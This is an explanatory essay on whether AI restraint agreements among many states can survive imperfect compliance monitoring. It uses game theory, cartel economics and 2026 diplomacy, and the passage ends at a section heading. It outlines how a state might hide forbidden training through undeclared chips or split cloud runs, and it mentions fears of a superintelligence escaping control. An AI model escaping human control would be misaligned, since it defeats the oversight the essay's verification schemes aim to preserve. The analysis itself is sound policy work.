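# The number of participating states and the stability of AI restraint under imperfect monitoring

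## What is AI restraint among many states, and what is noise?

A restraint agreement commits states to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No such agreement is in force, though researchers have drafted one. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the United States and China to start gaining time for AI control at their September 2026 meeting. Members of a restraint agreement would have to judge each other's compliance from imperfect evidence. Economists and political scientists have long suspected that this becomes harder, and agreements weaker, as membership grows.

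Suppose twenty states have joined an AI restraint agreement. In one of them, a data centre's operator has declared that it only runs existing AI models for customers. Inspectors find from the power meters that over two months the site used a tenth more electricity than that work can account for. Engineers may have underestimated the expected power draw, the cooling system may have used more power in hot weather, or somebody may have used the chips to train a forbidden model. The other nineteen governments must decide what to do before they know the cause.

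*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes the meter check as part of a system of accounting for compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. The operator declares its jobs, inspectors check that those jobs are genuine, and sensors such as power meters provide an estimate of all the computing the site did. The declared jobs should add up to that total. The paper lists predicting how much power a given job should draw as an open problem, so a gap of a tenth could well be a prediction error.

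For ambiguous findings like this one, they set out increasingly severe responses. The other members can ask for clarification, investigate the suspect site more closely, or demand to see more than the rules normally allow, up to the code itself. In an extreme case, they can insist that the state switch off its AI clusters while they investigate. They can also impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that no state can build up to a serious violation through a series of doubtful ones. Asking for clarification puts little burden on the state, but it gives a cheat time. A shutdown stops any forbidden work on the declared clusters, but it can do serious harm to a state that may have done nothing wrong.

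### What the states would limit

The most detailed draft text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ban is strict enough to cover the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which by the paper's figures took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

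An agreement could also limit the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues discuss capping the total computing power that a state or company may own. An advantage of this cap is that inspectors would only have to establish that nobody has hidden any chips, without checking what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues also want to locate existing chips and track new ones, but mainly so that inspectors can monitor their use.

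The draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, since better algorithms let a developer get more capability out of the same chips. This is probably the hardest part to check, because an algorithm fits on a laptop, while thousands of chips take up space and draw a lot of power. Evidence of a breach would come largely from interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

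### Why each state complies only while it pays

No authority above states can compel them to keep a promise. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) started from this fact and asked why states cooperate in some cases and fail to in others. A treaty can provide for sanctions, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, but member governments must choose to impose them. The agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state must find, year after year, that complying serves it better than cheating, given how it expects the others to respond.

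The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, the police hold two suspects and can convict them only of a minor offence unless one confesses. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. Replace silence with restraint and confession with racing, that is, developing frontier AI without limits, and the payoffs for two states might look like this (the first number in each cell goes to state A):

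| | State B restrains | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers are invented, and for a single round only their order matters. If B restrains, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and −1 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 0, when they could have had 1 each by restraining.

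The AI race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, and Oye warns against assuming that structure too quickly. If two governments both prefer an arms race to arms control, which he calls Deadlock, they have no common interest and inspection will not help. A government that believed an AI race would probably kill everyone might instead prefer restraint as long as everyone else showed it, and race only out of fear that others were already racing. Game theorists call that a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase rabbits if they doubt each other. Cooperation is easier in a Stag Hunt, though suspicion can still prevent it. The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case for an agreement, because in it a state wants to cheat even when it fully trusts the others.

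States can still cooperate if they meet in the same situation every year, because they can make next year's restraint depend on this year's conduct. How well this works depends on how much a government cares about next year. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes next year and 0.81 the year after. Oye's example of a low δ is a political leader in a final term of office.

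The temptation, g, is the extra amount a state gains from one year of cheating, as a multiple of its yearly gain from the agreement. In the table, a state earns 1 a year from mutual restraint and 2 in a year when it alone races, so cheating brings an extra 1 and g = 1.

A trigger strategy links this year to the next. A state following one restrains until a specified signal appears, then stops, either for a fixed time or for good. Suppose that the signal is the discovery of a breach, that discovery is certain, and that the other state then races forever. A state that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later year. At δ = 0.9, the losses from the first two of those years alone have a present value of 1.71, which is more than the gain, so the state restrains. At δ = 0.3, the losses from all later years have a present value of only about 0.43, so it cheats.

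There are two old objections to this reasoning. The first is that if everyone knows which round is the last, cheating in that round goes unpunished, so the threat of punishment also fails in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Oye thinks this matters little among states, since governments rarely know when the last round will come. The second objection is more serious for AI. Repetition helps only if each round leaves the game more or less as it was, and Oye grants that this condition is restrictive. A surprise attack, for example, may change what either side can do afterwards. A state that could turn one year of secret training into a permanent lead would be in much the same position as the attacker, and the threat that others would race next year would not deter it.

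### Noise

So far we have assumed that every state knows what the others did. Noise is error in the evidence of compliance, and it comes in two kinds. A false alarm is evidence that points to a breach when the state complied. A missed breach is one that the evidence does not reveal.

Undeclared chips are the obvious source of missed breaches. A state might divert a shipment before anyone registers it and install the chips at a site unknown to inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that a verifier could reliably find secret data centres, and would rather track chips from the few factories that make them. They also worry about distributed training, in which several modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, train one large model together. Rented cloud compute makes this easier to disguise, because a developer could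 split the work among half a dozen commercial providers in several member states, none of which would see anything that looked like a forbidden run.

False alarms can arise from legal success. If a laboratory in a member state releases a model far better than anyone thought possible within the training limit, its rivals will suspect a hidden training run, even if the real cause is an algorithmic advance, because the two would look the same from outside. Such a surprise is plausible, since Scher and colleagues stress how quickly the capability attainable with a fixed amount of compute rises. (If the agreement also restricts research, the advance might itself be a breach, but not the one the rivals suspect.) Informants can also cause false alarms. Baker and colleagues point out that cash rewards for whistleblowers could encourage invented accusations, and suggest paying only when independent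 evidence confirms the story.

Some breaches happen without any government ordering them. Oye separates problems of recognition, where a state cannot tell what another has done, from problems of control, where a government cannot direct its own organisations. A company that trains a forbidden model without its government's knowledge is a problem of control. The evidence of a breach is accurate, but other states may draw the wrong conclusion about the government's intentions.

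Sources disagree about how much noise there would be, though the more cautious view has better support for now. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that if inspectors were on site and free to question staff and examine hardware, an unapproved training run would be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of air-traffic control. That seems reasonable for sites that inspectors can enter, but it does not cover undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart, who assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state, think it is likely to be difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption alone. Baker and colleagues expect that verification could eventually work well, but they also say that the technical methods will remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

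Inspectors can make two kinds of error, flagging a state that complies and missing one that cheats, and they can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Let a be the yearly chance that a complying state is flagged, and b the yearly chance that a cheating state is flagged. If inspectors report every meter reading that is one per cent too high, both a and b rise. If they wait for a gap of thirty per cent, they will flag few complying states but miss many cheating ones. Better instruments can increase the difference between a and b, but as long as the data centres of complying and cheating states sometimes produce the same readings, no threshold eliminates both errors.

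### Who sees the evidence, and whom it incriminates

It also matters who receives the evidence. Under public monitoring, all members see the same imperfect signal, such as an inspectorate's report circulated to all twenty governments. Under private monitoring, each member sees its own signal, unknown to the others, as when one state's satellites photograph a suspicious building and another state's spies hear nothing. Even when a public signal is wrong, the members all see the same error and can respond together. If a state stops restraining because of a private signal, the others may think it is the one cheating. It can share its intelligence, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find national intelligence hard to verify. An AI agreement would probably involve both kinds of monitoring, since the draft by Scher and colleagues gives special support to independent verification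 by the United States and China.

Detecting a breach is different from attribution, which means establishing which state committed it. The strange meter reading at the data centre identifies the site but not necessarily the state responsible, because the customer who rented the chips may come from another member state. Other evidence isn't tied to a location. If the factories' records show 40,000 more chips than the members have declared between them, somebody is hiding chips, but the total alone doesn't show who. A state that knows it has complied can identify the culprit at once if the pact has two members, but if it has twenty, any of the other nineteen could be responsible.

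### Where the worry about numbers comes from

*A Theory of Oligopoly*, by the economist George Stigler (1964), raised the problem for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Each firm can profit by secretly undercutting the rest, and Stigler argued that policing such an agreement is a problem of information. In his model, firms rarely observe a secret price cut. They see that they are losing customers, which also happens by chance, and must decide when the losses are suspicious. In his main worked case, a firm suspects a rival when it sees a pattern that chance alone would produce about one time in ten.

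He then calculated how much business a price-cutter could take from its rivals before anyone noticed. With ten sellers and a hundred buyers, each with a 90 per cent chance of staying with its usual seller, a price-cutter could raise its sales by about 5 per cent by taking buyers from any one rival, and by about 50 per cent by taking them from all nine. The amount it could take from each rival hardly depended on how many rivals there were, so the total incentive to cheat grew roughly in proportion to their number. If the nine rivals combined their records, the price-cutter's total possible gain fell from about 50 per cent to about 29 per cent.

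Carlton and Peltzman (2010) call Stigler's article a landmark and say its theory is central to merger policy in most antitrust regimes. His evidence on the effect of numbers was modest, as he admitted. Across 345 American radio stations, advertising rates were only about 5 per cent lower in counties with twice as many stations, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The arithmetic also doesn't carry over directly to AI. A firm that cuts its price takes a few customers from each rival, so it gains more when it has more rivals, whereas a state that trains a forbidden model gains its lead over all the others at once.

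In the introduction to a 1985 symposium on international cooperation, Oye argued that cooperation among states becomes harder as their number grows. With more players, it is harder to identify common interests and negotiate over them, and it is more likely that at least one player discounts the future heavily or cannot tell cooperation from cheating. It is also harder to punish only the violator. If one of twenty prisoners confesses, the others can retaliate only by confessing too, which hurts everyone and can spread defection through the whole group. Oye's arguments were informal, without proofs, and he thought that international institutions could relieve some of the difficulty by defining violations clearly and directing punishment at the violator. In the symposium's concluding essay, Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane also suggested that institutions can reinforce reciprocity among states.

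This work has led to two claims about AI restraint. The first is that adding members creates more chances for restraint to break down by mistake. Twenty states have more data centres than two, any of those data centres can produce an odd meter reading, and a single false alarm may be enough to send every state back to racing. The second is that adding members makes it harder to tell which state cheated. An agreement could have either problem without the other. If every alarm identified the state it came from, the members could confine their response to that state, and a false alarm in a group of twenty need not end restraint among the other nineteen. If the only evidence were a worldwide count of missing chips, adding members might produce no extra alarms, but each alarm would leave more states under suspicion.

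## Which states would an AI agreement have to bind?

The data-centre example assumed twenty members. The number a real agreement would need depends on how much a state outside it could threaten the members. At present only the United States and China seem able to train a frontier model. Perhaps eighteen states, counting those two, could substantially help another state cheat, for instance by selling it chips or renting it a data centre. The United Nations has 193 members, and more of them will be able to train powerful models if training keeps getting cheaper.

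### Two states at the frontier

Press estimates in September 2026 gave the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. The first two figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues (2025), and probably come from there. If so, they describe early 2025 and are based on a list of 500 AI supercomputers that, by the paper's own estimate, covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. The paper also assigns each machine to the country where it is located, so a Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia adds to Malaysia's share.

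Still, only enormous errors would change the ranking. If the figures are roughly right, two governments have jurisdiction over 90% of the world's AI compute.

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) or China (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company's models have so far matched the best American ones. Britain is harder to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner.

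Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 how long a pause would last if other countries ignored it. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a pact between the two countries could work by itself for a while, and that other countries would need to join well before the end of the decades-long halt Scher and colleagues have in mind.

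### States that could help a cheat

A government secretly training a forbidden model would need chips, and no country makes advanced AI chips on its own. Nvidia designs most of them in the United States. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japan supplies chemicals and manufacturing equipment. China is building its own supply chain, with less advanced machines. An agreement that counts chips as they leave the factory would depend on these governments for an accurate count.

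Taiwan raises a legal difficulty. TSMC's factories there are probably the most useful place in the world to count chips, but neither the United States nor China recognises Taiwan as a state, and China would be very unlikely to accept Taiwan's signature next to its own. Diplomats have worked around this problem before. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a member.

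A cheat could also use chips in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, though companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The rule is meant to slow China down rather than to establish mutual restraint, but the countries it covers are places where a cheat might rent computing power. A restraint agreement would have to remove the exemption, since China would worry just as much about an American company training a forbidden model in Malaysia.

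The list could also include the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India, which are building large data centres, and France, Britain and Canada, which have experienced developers.

| Group | Members | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Able to train at the frontier now | United States, China | 2 |
| Able to give a cheat substantial help | The two above; Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany; Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil; the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India; France, Britain, Canada | 18 |
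| All states | Members of the United Nations | 193 |

The count in the middle row is a judgement call. Counting only indispensable suppliers would give six or seven states, while counting every country with a few thousand AI chips would give more than eighteen. But twenty is a reasonable round number for an agreement that includes the most important states.

### Why the first group could grow

As algorithms improve, it takes less computation to train a model to a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. This helps laggards less in an open race, because the leaders keep advancing too. But if a restraint agreement holds the leaders still while algorithms keep improving, every state outside the agreement gets closer to the frontier each year, even without buying more chips.

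Their draft bans training runs starting at 10^24 FLOP and monitors those starting at 10^22, a hundredfold gap. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, it will fall 81-fold in four years. A few months later, a developer could match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today with a run too small to need approval.

It would not need a large data centre either. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, which almost any government and a great many companies could afford. Running at half their peak speed, they would need four years to train a model that takes 10^24 operations with today's methods. With the methods of about 2030, the same model would take 10^22 operations, which the chips could perform in about two weeks.

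There are two reasons to discount this arithmetic. First, Scher and colleagues set the threshold for their ban low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so a state that reached it would not necessarily have built anything dangerous. Second, if the draft's restrictions on research worked, the number of capable states would grow slowly. However, breaches of those restrictions would be hard to detect, and progress is sometimes sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer architecture on which today's language models are based, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

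Open-weight models shorten the path further, because a state that has never trained a large model can start from one. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download the model and train it further. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both open-weight, and training each took more computation than the draft would allow anyone to use in future. The draft therefore sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, but no treaty can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

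A state that can download a model still needs chips and skilled researchers to improve on the best one. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers in the world have the skills to contribute. Open weights probably matter more for how many states can come near the frontier than for how many can push past it. China's government is encouraging the spread of open models. Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

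### Who joins under the two detailed proposals

Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join the agreement but very few to govern it. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve each change.

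They expect the two powers' influence to bring in most of the rest, helped by benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The draft also puts states that stay out at a disadvantage. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence, and members would impose export controls on everyone else. If these measures failed, members could turn to economic sanctions, and to stronger measures against a state that seemed to be building superintelligence. Each member also promises not to obstruct reasonable efforts to stop such work in non-member states.

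In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about what the group thinks governments should do. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Their agreement starts with the two countries and later adds states with major AI programmes or important positions in the chip supply chain.

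The two proposals differ in which states the founders would recruit. Plan A selects new members by how they could help or undermine the agreement, so its membership would roughly match the middle row of the table. Scher and colleagues want every state to join because they think a single superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If training costs keep falling, Plan A would have to admit more and more states, and the two membership lists would slowly converge. If research restrictions keep costs from falling, Plan A could stay at around twenty members and avoid the work of recruiting the other 170 or so.

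Under both plans, the number of members is a poor guide to how many governments could cause the agreement to collapse. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a small country with no AI industry might sign, receive the agreement's benefits and never be able to race. Adding that country creates few new chances for a false alarm, far fewer than adding Japan or the United Arab Emirates, which have data centres that someone would have to check.

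### What governments have agreed so far

Nothing that governments signed or announced in 2026 contains a binding limit on AI development.

The United States and China have reached the stage of talks on AI. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

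It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Before leaving for China, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The dialogue's aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing advanced models. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and AI came up, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by 24 November.

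The Shenzhen talks produced little on AI. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise appears in no written statement from the talks. It concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could keep it and still train whatever they liked. Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

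Other governments have been more willing to sign statements. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, is dated 21 September and had 22 signatories that day, from twenty states and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). Press counts differ, perhaps because the statement remains open to other leaders. The signatories include Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

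The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and governments to coordinate standards and report serious incidents to each other. Their most ambitious request is for UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would provide some of what a restraint agreement needs, but the signatories only ask states to explore the idea, and the statement doesn't specify what states should do once a threshold has been crossed.

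Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris on 9 November, and the Government of the Netherlands published it the next day. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, so the declaration covers some of the main American developers even though the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

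The developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to having mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training. They do not promise to use these mechanisms, and the text sets no level of compute or capability at which anyone must stop. Policymakers, researchers and developers also commit to a common framework for evaluating models and to sharing information about incidents. They agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

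Twenty-four states have signed at least one of the two documents. They include only eight of the eighteen states in the table and neither of the two at the frontier. So the governments most willing to call for control mostly have little AI of their own to restrain.

The American position makes a global body unlikely for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran. A day later he was promoting joint guardrails with Xi. The two statements are consistent if he objects to international authorities but not to deals between leaders. Taken literally, though, the first statement would also rule out a training cap that only China and the United States signed.

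### Two powers first, or many from the start?

The case for starting with only the United States and China is mostly practical. If they have nine tenths of the compute and the best developers, a deal between them would prevent most of what an agreement is meant to prevent, and two governments can settle terms faster than twenty. Each would also know whom to suspect of a violation. Trump seems to share this view, since he portrayed the two countries as the only leading players at his press conference after visiting China, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Scher and colleagues add that the two could together put pressure on other states that neither could exert alone.

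One objection is that the draft by Scher and colleagues is unfair, because two governments would initially decide which chips everyone else may own. Xi, speaking in Shanghai in July, warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and said that its development should not be a solo performance by one country. He was arguing against American dominance, and his government is happy to negotiate with Washington in private, so his remarks don't make China an opponent of two-power deals. But China also has to consider the 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, with which it formed AI partnerships at the Shanghai conference (Asia Times, 2026). They may not welcome an arrangement that keeps other countries from catching up with the two leaders.

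The Call for Control raises a similar concern more gently. It calls for stronger oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and for countries in every region to have the expertise to evaluate models. The Paris signatories declared that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks.

The strength of the fairness objection depends on what the two powers would give up. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China have more votes than any other country but face the same limits on training, so they would give up their lead. A looser arrangement, in which the two manage risks together but keep developing AI as fast as they like, would be much harder to defend to other countries. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants something close to this, in which the two countries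 manage risks jointly while the United States keeps its technological advantage.

The other objection is that two powers can't restrain AI by themselves for long. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China in charge, but they agree with this objection as firmly as anyone, and they estimate that such a pact would have only a couple of years before someone else caught up. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to control what their companies sell from early on, and they could reasonably ask for a say in return.

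Almost nobody proposes that two states alone should restrain AI permanently, or thinks that 193 could negotiate a treaty before the two largest had reached an understanding. The remaining disagreement is over how soon the other sixteen or so states should get a vote. Until then, they could help by enforcing export controls without promising to restrain any AI programme of their own, so only two states would have to watch each other for breaches. The others would still matter, because a supplier that enforced its controls carelessly could let chips reach a secret data centre, and the two members might then blame each other.

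## Is cooperation harder with more members when cheating is visible?

Suppose inspectors made no mistakes, so that every member of a restraint agreement learned of every breach within a year and knew who had committed it. Adding members would then make the agreement harder to keep if states were competing for a prize that one of them could take from the rest, and easier if each state's restraint made all the others safer. In the second case, though, many states might prefer not to join.

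The calculation for two states applies to any number of states. A state that cheats gains g (the temptation) this year and loses 1 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, those losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). Cheating brings no net gain if this sum is at least g, which requires δ to be at least g/(1 + g). With g = 1, the threshold is 0.5. If adding members raises g, states have to be more patient to keep the agreement.

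### When a cheat can take what the others share

Suppose the n members of a cartel sell the same product and agree to charge the monopoly price. Together they earn 100 a year, split equally. A firm that charges slightly less wins all the customers and earns almost 100 for a year, until the others cut their prices to cost and nobody earns anything. With two firms, a cheat gains about 50 more than its usual 50, so g = 1. With ten firms, a member's share is only 10 and cheating brings about 90 more, so g = 9. In general g = n − 1, which puts the threshold at 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two firms, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. The threshold rises because adding members shrinks each one's share of the gain but doesn't change how much a cheat can earn, as Levenstein and Suslow (2006) explain in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of research on cartels.

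Few firms could take over a whole market at once, so economists also study firms that choose how much to produce and let the price adjust. Suppose the price equals 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing. Two firms that compete earn 16 each. If they share a monopolist's output, they earn 18 each. If one then exceeds its quota while the other keeps to it, the cheat earns 20.25. The cheat gains 2.25 now and loses 2 in every later year, so the threshold is 0.53. With ten firms, each earns 1.19 by competing and 3.60 by cooperating, and a lone cheat earns 10.89, so the threshold rises to 0.75.

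With n firms, the threshold is (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n), or 0.64 for five firms. It rises more slowly than under price competition because here the profit from cheating also shrinks as firms are added. It still rises because, from two firms to ten, the profit from cheating falls by only about half, while a loyal member's profit falls by four fifths.

Coleff and Rubbini (2025) argue in a preliminary paper, *On Collusion and the Number of Firms*, that economists have drawn too much from these thresholds. Competition also hurts firms more when there are more competitors. In the same example, an agreement among eleven firms raises each one's profit from 1 to 3.27, while one between two firms raises it only from 16 to 18. Firms in a crowded market may therefore want a cartel more, even if they find it harder to sustain.

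They also propose asking which agreement is the best that firms of a given patience could keep, whereas economists usually ask how patient firms must be to keep the most profitable one. Ten firms with δ = 0.6 are too impatient to hold output down to the monopoly level, where each would earn 3.60 a year, but they could keep a looser quota that earns each about 3.33. States too impatient to keep a strict cap on training might likewise be able to keep a higher one.

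This works only if a small breach brings a small advantage. Under price competition, the threshold is 1 − 1/n no matter how small the agreed price rise is, because a firm that undercuts the others even slightly wins the whole market. An AI race would be similar if a slightly better model were enough for lasting dominance.

### When restraint makes everyone safer

Now suppose each state that restrains gives every member, itself included, a safety benefit h, and gives up profits and military uses worth c. The economist Scott Barrett studied this structure in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), with environmental treaties in mind. Let h = 1 and c = 1.5. A state that restrains gives up 1.5 and gets back only 1 from its own restraint, so it would gain 0.5 by cheating, however many members there are.

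But the punishment for cheating grows with n. Each state is better off than in a race by 0.5 a year if two states restrain, and by 8.5 if ten do. A state that cheats would lose this benefit every year afterwards. The threshold, (c − h)/((n − 1)h), therefore falls from 0.5 for two states to 0.06 for ten.

This result assumes that every new member adds as much safety as each of the first two did. Most AI compute is in the United States and China, so a twentieth member would add very little at present. This would not weaken the agreement if that member's temptation to cheat were proportionally small, since only the ratio of c to h matters. But suppose ten states together posed the same danger that two did before, so that h fell to 0.2, while each still had to give up 1.5. The threshold would then be 0.72, and adding members would again make the agreement more fragile.

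One state's cheating could also destroy the benefit for everyone. If Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, restraint by nineteen states out of twenty is nearly worthless. Suppose each state gives up 1.5 a year by restraining itself and gets 3 a year if every state does the same, but nothing otherwise. If the harm follows at once, a state that cheats loses its net gain of 1.5 and gets nothing in return, as in a Stag Hunt. If the harm takes a year to arrive, the state gets 3 for one year and loses 1.5 in every later year. The threshold is then 0.5, whether there are two members or twenty.

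Cooperation is still harder with more members, because each state must trust all the others. A state that restrains gives up 1.5 and gets back 3 only if all the others restrain too, so restraint is worth trying only if the chance of that is at least one half. Suppose a government thinks each of the others is 95 per cent likely to comply, independently of the rest. With one partner, that is well above one half, but with nineteen, the chance that all of them comply is only 38 per cent, so the government would race even though it would prefer that everyone restrain.

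The table gives the lowest δ at which restraint holds in each case.

| | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat takes the whole prize (price competition) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cheat takes part of it (quantity competition) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Each state's restraint adds safety | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| One cheat ends the benefit for all, a year later | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

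Which row fits AI depends on what governments believe about it. A government that expects the leader in AI to gain lasting military or economic dominance is like the cartel member, because it gains what its rivals lose. The third row is closer for a government that thinks every frontier project carries some separate risk of disaster. The last row fits a government that expects the first superintelligence to escape control no matter who builds it.

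Washington's export controls on China suggest that it sees at least part of the stakes as a prize. Most governments probably hold some mixture of these beliefs, and the mixture could shift quickly after a serious accident. With the invented numbers used here, the mixture hardly matters for a pact between two states, since all four rows start near 0.5, but for twenty states it determines whether almost any government could keep the agreement or almost none could.

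### Why states may prefer to stay out

The third row is probably too optimistic, because it relies on a threat that the members might not carry out. If one of ten states cheats for a year and the rest then race forever, each of the nine gives up 8.5 a year to punish a single breach. All ten would gain by agreeing to resume restraint, and a state that foresees this has little to fear from cheating.

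Barrett therefore considers only punishments that the punishers would not want to negotiate away. In the strategy he proposes, called Getting-Even, a state that has cheated for a year must restrain itself for a year while all the others race. With h = 1 and c = 1.5, each punisher gets 1 in that year, from the offender's restraint. If they forgave the offender immediately, each would get n − 1.5. With two states this is 0.5, so the victim prefers to punish, but with three it is 1.5, so the punishers prefer to forgive. Full restraint is therefore possible between two states but not among three. Barrett finds that having only some of the others race would not help.

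In this model, an agreement can include at most 1 + c/h states. This limit is large only when there is little to gain. With h = 1 and c = 149, the agreement could include 150 states, each giving up 149 a year to receive 150.

A state can also avoid restraint without breaking any promise, by never signing. To study this, Barrett assumes that every member keeps its word. States first decide whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and the outsiders race.

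With ten states, and again h = 1 and c = 1.5, a single member would not restrain, since it would lose 0.5. Two members restrain and get 0.5 each, while the eight outsiders get 2 each without restraining. A third state would get 1.5 instead of 2 if it joined, so it stays out. If one of the two members left, the other would stop restraining and both would get nothing, so both stay in. The agreement therefore settles at two members, and the ten states together gain 17 a year, compared with 85 under complete restraint. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion with two earlier models.

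The same problem exists for cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) calls a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In its model, members hold back output to keep the price up, while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price and always earn more than members. In the worked example, the only stable cartel has three firms, however many more the industry has. The paper also cites an earlier remark by Stigler that the promoter of a merger can expect other firms to encourage it but not to join.

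The countries in Barrett's model are identical, so it can't be used to predict which two would restrain themselves. For AI, the obvious pair is the United States and China. Outsiders that caught up with them could gain a great deal by continuing to race.

### Making it costly to stay out

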